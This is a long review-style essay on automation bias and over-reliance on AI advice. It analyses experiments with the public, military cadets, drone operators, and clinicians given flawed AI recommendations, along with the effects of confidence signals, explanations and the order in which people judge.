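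Aversion to automated advice can be as dangerous as deference to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments and did not find it. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, repeated that result. It also found "selective adherence", in which people followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the group concerned.

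The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because they relied on an algorithm. The officials may have been more cautious than usual, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. One positive result out of two is weak evidence that officials mainly use algorithms to confirm their prejudices.

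Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a person's, while Skitka and colleagues compared an automated aid with no aid. Their findings can both be right if people give too much weight to advice in general. Kahn and colleagues' study of military cadets is consistent with this explanation, since the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 percent of the time) as for an algorithm (6.5 percent). If so, replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

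### What makes people defer or resist

People defer more when a task is hard. In experiments on classifying shapes, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that participants sought automated help more often on difficult trials and that the help influenced them more. This is sensible up to a point, because people who are struggling have more to gain from advice, but they are also less able to tell when it is wrong.

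Experience makes people better at the task, but it may also get them used to systems that rarely fail, which could explain Mosier's results with pilots. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that experience weakened the effect of wrong advice on radiologists reading mammograms but did not remove it.

Familiarity with AI may matter separately. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to algorithmic advice, while those with a little more showed automation bias, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from that survey who had attended university. Each participant classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change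 their answer.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching 8.5 percent of the time when it had been thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it.

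A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, about what they would get by guessing. People who are guessing have more reason to accept advice than people who can do the task. The two groups were also surveyed three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

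Seeing a system make mistakes usually reduces deference, but the effect depends on the kind of mistake. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) studied 68 people monitoring drones with a collision warning aid. Some versions of the aid tended to miss collisions, and others tended to give false alarms. The study measured compliance, which is acting on the aid's warnings, and reliance, which is trusting that all is well when the aid is silent. Participants complied more with the versions that tended to miss collisions and relied more on those that tended to give false alarms.

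That broadly matches the arithmetic of overrides. If a system often gives false alarms, its warnings are weak evidence of a problem, but its silence is reassuring. If it often misses problems, its warnings are stronger evidence than its silence. Yet participants' ratings of their trust in the aid fell by similar amounts for both kinds of error, so a trust questionnaire would not have distinguished people at risk of commission errors from people at risk of omission errors.

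Long runs without mistakes make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits the caseworker's 17 hours of checking per mistake found. A highly accurate system may still be the better choice for a hospital or a welfare office, because it produces fewer errors for people to miss.

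In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. If they had simply grown averse to the chatbot, they would have followed fewer of its correct answers too, but they followed slightly more, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They still accepted most of the wrong answers. Because the experiment introduced payment and feedback together, it can't show which of them helped.

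In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per question followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72 and 75 percent). But when Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for people without time pressure. People in a hurry may well suspect that the advice is wrong but not have time to work out the right answer.

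In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

### Measuring over-reliance

Counting how often people agree with a system can't reveal over-reliance, since they may agree because both are right. A better method records each person's judgement before and after the advice. Two shares then matter:

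- Reversal rate: of the correct first judgements that met wrong advice, the share that people changed to the wrong answer.
- Correction rate: of the wrong first judgements that met correct advice, the share that people put right.

Suppose an operator makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. She is right in 700 of them before seeing any advice, the system is right in 800, and their errors are independent. In 140 cases she is right and the system is wrong, and in 240 she is wrong and the system is right. If she gives up 25 percent of the 140 correct judgements and corrects 75 percent of the 240 mistakes, she loses 35 right answers and gains 180. She ends with 845, more than she or the system would get right alone, even though a 25 percent reversal rate might look alarming.

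If both rates were 50 percent, she would lose 70 right answers and gain 120, ending with 750. She would not be distinguishing good advice from bad, so she would do best to accept all of it and match the system's 800. The gap between the two rates measures how well she tells good advice from bad. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the gains and losses also need to be weighted by harm.

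Kahn and colleagues counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of the trials counted. Those trials include ones in which the advice was correct, so the reversal rate would be higher.

Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they saw the advice, but the group that worked without the chatbot allows a rough estimate of the advice's effect. That group got 46 percent of the questions right. Accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong, a net loss of 31 percent of the answers people would have got right alone. It was about 25 points higher when the chatbot was right, a gain of 46 percent of the answers they would have got wrong. Both figures include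 questions on which people never consulted the chatbot, so the effect was probably larger when they did.

Omission errors need a different measure, because when a system fails to flag a problem, it gives no advice to accept or reject. Researchers have to compare how many problems people catch with and without the system, as Skitka and colleagues did.

Asking people for a first judgement also changes what they do, because they have to examine the case before they see the advice. A caseworker who opens an already flagged file has no first judgement to reverse. Experiments that ask for a first judgement may therefore understate how often she would follow a wrong flag.

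## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

Clinicians know far more about illness than most people know about logic puzzles, and their mistakes can do more damage. Some have also taken courses on the weaknesses of AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with that training would catch a chatbot's errors.

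### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions, making 264 cases in all. The doctors could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, they wanted the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

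Three assessors marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The best diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative 9, with fewer points for supporting and opposing findings and for sensible next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given advice containing errors averaged 73.3 percent. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 points overall and 18.3 points for the top diagnosis, both statistically significant.

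These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three was twice the average, or about 23 points on the main score and 29 on the top diagnosis, before adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors was probably larger still.

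But the trial compared flawed advice only with good advice, so it can't show that flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed similar vignettes. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent. The lower score may not be a fair baseline for the later trial, in which doctors whose advice had errors in half the cases scored 73.3 percent. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 71.4 percent in the earlier trial and 84.9 percent in the later one, so the cases or the doctors probably differed, and doctors without advice might also have scored higher in the later trial.

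In the earlier trial, doctors also deferred too little at times. GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, the doctors did better than the AI in 31 percent of cases. Qazi attributes this to red flags and contextual details that the AI missed. But the doctors also turned down a good deal of advice that would have helped them. The team has since run *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of whether a nudge can help doctors match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

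### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that the 2025 trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also do worse. To tell whether the software itself mattered, the trial would have needed another group of doctors who received the same errors under a human colleague's name. An equal drop in that group's scores would mean the errors themselves caused the drop, while a smaller one would mean doctors were deferring to the software because it was software.

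*Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to advice on chest X-rays when it is labelled as coming from an AI system. Human experts wrote all the advice, some of it wrong, and the researchers gave part of it the AI label. Radiologists rated the advice with that label as lower in quality, but doctors with less expertise in X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label.

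The label on the advice sometimes matters. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) used the same materials but gave only correct advice, and doctors were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. When the advice is wrong, though, the evidence still favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

Their objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to install a chatbot, because a fault in widely used software can reach thousands of doctors, while a colleague's mistaken letter reaches one or two. It matters more for judging the doctors, who had learned to use GPT-4o in its normal state and had no reason to expect serious errors in half of its recommendations. Their trust may have been about right for the tool they knew. If so, the trial measured how much a sudden drop in quality harms doctors' decisions, rather than how gullible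 the doctors were.

### Learning from patients' recoveries

A doctor who uses a system for long enough might discover its errors by seeing what happens to the patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 223 people who said they were doctors, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific.

Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

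The experiment with a working drug had 105 participants. In it, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The experiment with a useless drug had 118 participants. In that one, 70 percent of both treated and untreated patients recovered, so the correct answer was 0.

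| Drug | AI's label for the patient | Patients treated | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

If the patients had been real and the disease fatal, following the label would have led to deaths. With the working drug, the average participant left about 13 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated, so six or seven fewer recovered. Among the high-sensitivity patients, one or two fewer recovered.

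The participants' own choices made the error harder to see. They gave the working drug to about 27 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients and 17 of the 30 low-sensitivity ones, so on average roughly 19 of the first group recovered and 14 of the second. Anyone who counted recoveries would have thought the AI was right. To find the mistake, a participant had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group. With 27 in one group and 17 in the other, those rates could easily differ by 20 points by chance. A doctor who sticks with a validated classification after so few patients isn't being unreasonable, and Vinas and colleagues point out that most doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

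That defence doesn't work for the useless drug. The average participant left about 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated and saw around 13 of them recover anyway. The results from all 60 patients made a benefit of more than about 23 points unlikely, but participants rated the drug at two to three times that. The drug and the recovery rates were the same for both groups, so the label caused the 20-point difference between their ratings. The AI can't be responsible for the whole mistake, since people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered without it.

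Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that was told the labels came from a person. However, their 2025 study with members of the public had found the same pattern without describing the classification as the work of an AI. In the experiment with the working drug, participants' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability made no significant difference to how often they treated patients. This too suggests that the label mattered more than its source. The task included no medical histories, test results or information about whether anyone had validated the system. A real doctor would have more reasons to doubt a label, but also more distractions from counting recoveries.

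### Estimates that drift towards the software's

Many clinical judgements are estimates, and a clinician can move part of the way towards a wrong answer without accepting it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 28 experts, nearly all of them practising pathologists, what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The estimate matters because a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

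Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's predictions. The researchers had trained a real system, so its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the others, partly because many of those came from datasets it had not been trained on.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or 7 percent, an expert who had been on the correct side without the AI followed a wrong prediction to the other side. In 29, an expert who had been on the wrong side without the AI followed a correct prediction to the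 correct side.

So the AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but changes towards its predictions moved slightly more estimates to the wrong side of the 25 percent line than to the correct side. Suppose a sample contains 20 percent tumour cells, and a pathologist who would have said 22 moves halfway towards a prediction of 36. Her new estimate of 29 is only seven points further out, but she now wrongly passes the sample as fit for sequencing. In another sample, a correction from 80 to 65 may remove a much larger error without affecting any decision, because both estimates are above the line.

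The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, so the reversal rate would be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists find this task difficult, and one who estimates 24 percent today might estimate 27 percent two weeks later without any help. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7 percent is similar to the 6 to 11 percent that a 2012 review found in other medical specialties.

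Statistical modelling suggested that the experts gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate (0.44 against 0.55). Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are equally good and independent, but the experts also moved towards predictions that were worse than their own estimates, although not as far.

Under time pressure, participants gave the AI's prediction more weight, 0.48 compared with 0.41. Harmful changes at the 25 percent line were equally common, with 19 in each condition, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 points. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The increase in severity could be due to chance, because there were few such cases and the errors varied widely. The evidence for greater reliance on the AI is stronger, though a countdown on each image doesn't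 closely reproduce the pressure of a pathologist's backlog.

### What experience changes

Experts with more years in the job relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). Among equally confident experts, those with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. Reliance was also slightly lower among people who had been more confident when working alone, but higher among those who were more confident with the AI's help.

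The best-known evidence on experience is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, from 2023. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. All of the first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

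| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are much larger than those in the chatbot trial. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The design may have exaggerated the effect, because the radiologists first saw only correct suggestions, and then 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong. Like the chatbot trial, this study compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged alone.

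Experience can also lead people to reject good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) recorded 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after clinicians saw an AI's diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its answer 66 percent of the time, senior residents 84 percent and junior residents 80 percent. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right only 42 percent of the time. Across all the clinicians, accepted answers were right 96 percent of the time.

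In that study, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI's answer had matched the clinician's original diagnosis, so at most 13 were cases of following bad advice. Measuring automation bias therefore requires checking what the software recommended, as well as counting the correct diagnoses that clinicians abandoned.

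Junior doctors have the most to gain and lose from using an AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most, alongside the mammography result. But the emergency medicine specialists in the 2026 study improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors sometimes need the help too.

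Other studies differ on how much people defer to wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that separated right advice from wrong. Wrong advice often lowered performance, but people tended to agree with it less, and experts were less likely to follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The pilot contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly kept to their own judgement. Explanations may not make much difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians advised by a biased model were right 63.9 percent of the time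 with explanations and 61.7 percent without.

### When the software misses something

Most of these experiments study commission errors, but in cancer screening an omission error can be worse. If the software marks nothing on a mammogram that contains a tumour, the woman may go home and not return for years.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that compared reading mammograms with and without AI. Readers who used the AI typically caught 39 percent of the cancers it had missed, while unaided readers caught 71 percent. Eye-tracking showed that readers with the AI looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images (0.44 against 0.47) and for slightly less time at each. These small differences probably don't explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not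 marked it.

False alarms did not have the same effect. When the AI marked something harmless, aided readers correctly cleared the image 39 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for unaided readers. A radiologist can examine and reject a specific mark, but she has no mark to check when the AI misses a tumour.

Relying on the absence of a mark can still be reasonable, because few women who are screened have cancer. A hospital needs to know both how many cancers readers catch because the software marked them and how many they miss because it didn't.

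### From planted errors to a net effect

An experiment with planted errors can show how much harm a piece of wrong advice does. But the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong, so the overall result is weak evidence about whether clinicians are better off with the system. Judging that requires knowing how clinicians perform with and without the advice, both on cases where it is right and on cases where it is wrong.

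*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors in Madrid and simulated patients, using cases chosen for their difficulty. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses that the doctor never saw. The study lists the company that makes the assistant among its affiliations.

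When the assistant was wrong and doctors could see its diagnosis, their first diagnosis matched its error in 57 percent of consultations. When its diagnosis was hidden, doctors still made the same error in 40 percent, which indicates how often they would have made it without the advice. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 57 percent figure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

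The published counts also show how often the first diagnosis was correct. When the assistant was right, doctors who saw its advice were correct in 73 of 89 consultations (82 percent) and unaided doctors in 47 of 73 (64 percent), a benefit of about 18 points. When it was wrong, doctors who saw its advice were correct in 6 of 51 (12 percent) and unaided doctors in 14 of 47 (30 percent), a loss of about 18 points. Unaided doctors did much worse on the cases the assistant got wrong, which suggests that the same cases tended to be hard for both.

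If e is the assistant's error rate, the net effect in percentage points is 17.6 × (1 − e) − 18.0 × e. The table gives the result for several error rates, including the study's 38 percent.

| Assistant's error rate | Correct first diagnosis without it | Correct first diagnosis with it | Net effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 79% | +16 |
| 10% | 61% | 75% | +14 |
| 20% | 57% | 68% | +11 |
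| 38% | 51% | 55% | +4 |
| 50% | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | 40% | −4 |

On these figures, the assistant helps if it is wrong less than about 49 percent of the time, assuming every wrong diagnosis is equally harmful. If the mistakes it causes were three times as harmful as the ones it prevents, perhaps because it tends to lead doctors to dismiss serious diagnoses, the limit would fall to about 25 percent.

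The table is based on small numbers. Allowing for chance, right advice could have helped by about 4 to 31 percentage points and wrong advice could have hurt by about 2 to 34, so the true limit could be far from 49 percent. Chance alone also did not determine which consultations the assistant got wrong, because it listened to the conversation, and doctors who could see its prompts may have asked different questions. The evidence of benefit is stronger for the study's main measure, whether any of up to three diagnoses was correct, which rose from 62 to 75 percent after adjustment.

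GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026 standards, and a newer one would probably belong nearer the top of the table. But the table assumes that each right or wrong suggestion has the same effect whatever the error rate, and in practice doctors may check a better system less. The benefit also depends on how hard the cases are. Most of the improvement on the main measure came from the harder half of the cases, and in the easiest quarter doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. Part of that drop may come from how the cases were sorted, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined easy cases as those on which unaided doctors had done well, which would include some lucky successes. If the rest is real, an ordinary doctors' surgery that sees many routine complaints could gain much less than the table suggests, even from an assistant that is seldom wrong.

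## Measures that help people check automated advice

A hospital could stop its doctors from following wrong advice by teaching them to distrust all advice, but it would also lose the benefit of right advice. The operator in the earlier example made 700 right decisions in 1,000 on her own and 845 with a system's help. Suppose a warning makes her two-fifths less likely to change her mind, whether the advice is right or wrong. Wrong advice then leads her to give up 21 right answers instead of 35, and a researcher who counted only those errors would think the warning had worked. But she also corrects only 108 mistakes instead of 180, so her total falls to 787 right decisions.

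*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) avoids this mistake by defining appropriate reliance as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Researchers therefore have to test a measure on both right and wrong advice, and account for the time it takes.

### Confidence signals

Qazi's team tested a remedy after planted errors lowered doctors' scores in its first trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

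According to the trial's registry entry, three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 percent, and green only if all three are completely confident.

Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged across sound and flawed recommendations. That average could reflect a gain of about 15 points on flawed recommendations and no change on sound ones, or a gain of roughly 20 points on flawed ones and a loss of 5 on sound ones. In the second case, the signals would lower the average score by 2.5 points in a hospital where only 10 percent of recommendations are wrong. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so either could have caused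 the improvement.

Planted errors probably make the light look better than it is. The three models were rating a recommendation that somebody had altered, not a mistake ChatGPT had made itself. When a model makes its own mistake, it may well be confident in it, and models trained on similar text may share the mistake. Similarly, a clinician who rereads the scan that misled the software may be misled too.

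A warning signal that is sometimes wrong can lead a doctor to catch fewer errors than she would with no signal. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a simplified warning light turns red for 70 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. A recommendation marked red then has a 44 percent chance of being wrong, and one marked green has less than a 4 percent chance. Concentrating on the 160 reds makes sense and saves a lot of time, but a doctor who accepts every green will miss 30 errors. If she used to catch 40 of the 100 errors by checking everything briefly, she now has to catch more than 40 of the 70 marked red to do better than before.

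The closest evidence on misleading signals comes from a study of used-car prices, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 240 people judged car prices with an AI that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

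Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right, but people followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. If doctors respond in the same way, a mistaken green light will do harm, and they may benefit little from a correct red one. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability. A red light does something similar if doctors know how to interpret it.

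### Explanations

Regulators have encouraged developers to explain their systems' outputs, in the hope that users will notice mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged the causes of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate without AI. Predictions from a biased model, shown without explanations, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and, as noted earlier, adding explanations made little difference.

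Image-based explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points. This was not statistically significant, and the true effect could have been anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But AuntMinnieEurope reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have realised that the highlighting was a sign of bias.

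Explanations may add little to people's accuracy, even when the AI is good. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI's predictions. Also highlighting the relevant parts of the image raised their accuracy to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

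Written explanations are more persuasive. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to their accuracy.

| What people saw with the AI's prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
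|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A language model's written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong, because it made people more likely to follow the AI either way. It still gave the best overall result. On these figures, a written explanation beats a bare prediction as long as the AI is wrong less than about 42 percent of the time and all mistakes are equally bad. The AI was right on about 83 percent of the images, while the people using it averaged 76 percent, so this is an argument for deferring to a good AI. The explanations weren't helping people to check its advice. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople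 even found vague explanations more convincing.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs without a list to choose from. Without help, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. A prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and a written explanation least (17.7), though the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can test an explanation against what they know, but less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

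That is plausible, but the doctors' resilience is less impressive than it sounds, because they were right only about one time in nine and so had few right answers to lose. Xu and colleagues reply that medical students were more deferential on the same task. But they counted people as deferential if they got no right answers on the images the AI got wrong, and each person saw only two or three of those. Someone who ignored the AI but didn't recognise those diseases would be counted as deferential. The same problem affects their finding that deferential people performed worst without help, since weak performers were more likely to miss those images anyway.

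Written explanations did help the doctors judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who realises she is unsure can at least order another test.

The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI, but the brief answers and lists produced no significant improvement.

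Radiologists who saw an AI's list of five possible diagnoses followed its top diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with about 30 percent for those who saw a step-by-step argument. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes doctors forget there could be a sixth. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the AI's mistakes. Their results support this only in comparison with lists, because radiologists followed wrong brief answers as rarely as wrong step-by-step arguments, in 25 to 31 percent of cases.

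Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its advice, which was right in 80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the brief answers. Step-by-step arguments still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. They note that this excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Even so, much of the benefit may have come from better advice rather than better checking.

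### Judging before seeing the advice

Kempt and Nagel propose that software should hold back its answer until the doctor has committed to her own. This protects her independent judgement, but it may also make her reluctant to change her mind, even when the software is right.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American clinicians a customised version of GPT-4 and compared two orders of work. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The system could also show both groups a comparison of the clinician's analysis with the AI's, including criticisms of each diagnosis.

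Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who saw it second scored 75 percent beforehand and 82 percent afterwards. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was a significant difference. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so clinicians who moved further towards its answers would be expected to do better on average. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well either order protects a doctor from a wrong answer.

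Among clinicians who answered before consulting the AI, consulting it improved the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Answering first took about a minute longer per case. That difference was not significant at first, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

Answering first also caused a technical problem. Clinicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to copy them despite instructions to ignore the clinician's view. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI did. A clinician could easily mistake the copied diagnoses for independent confirmation. To prevent copying, the software should analyse the case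 before it receives the clinician's answer, and show its analysis afterwards.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters if people judge an image before or after seeing the AI's answer. Participants who saw the AI's answer first later reconsidered each image with that answer hidden, and their final accuracy was about the same as that of participants who judged first. People deferred more often when they saw the AI's answer first. Among laypeople the difference averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not significant. Among doctors given written explanations it was 19 points, but the study divided 153 doctors into eight groups, so this difference amounts to about four people.

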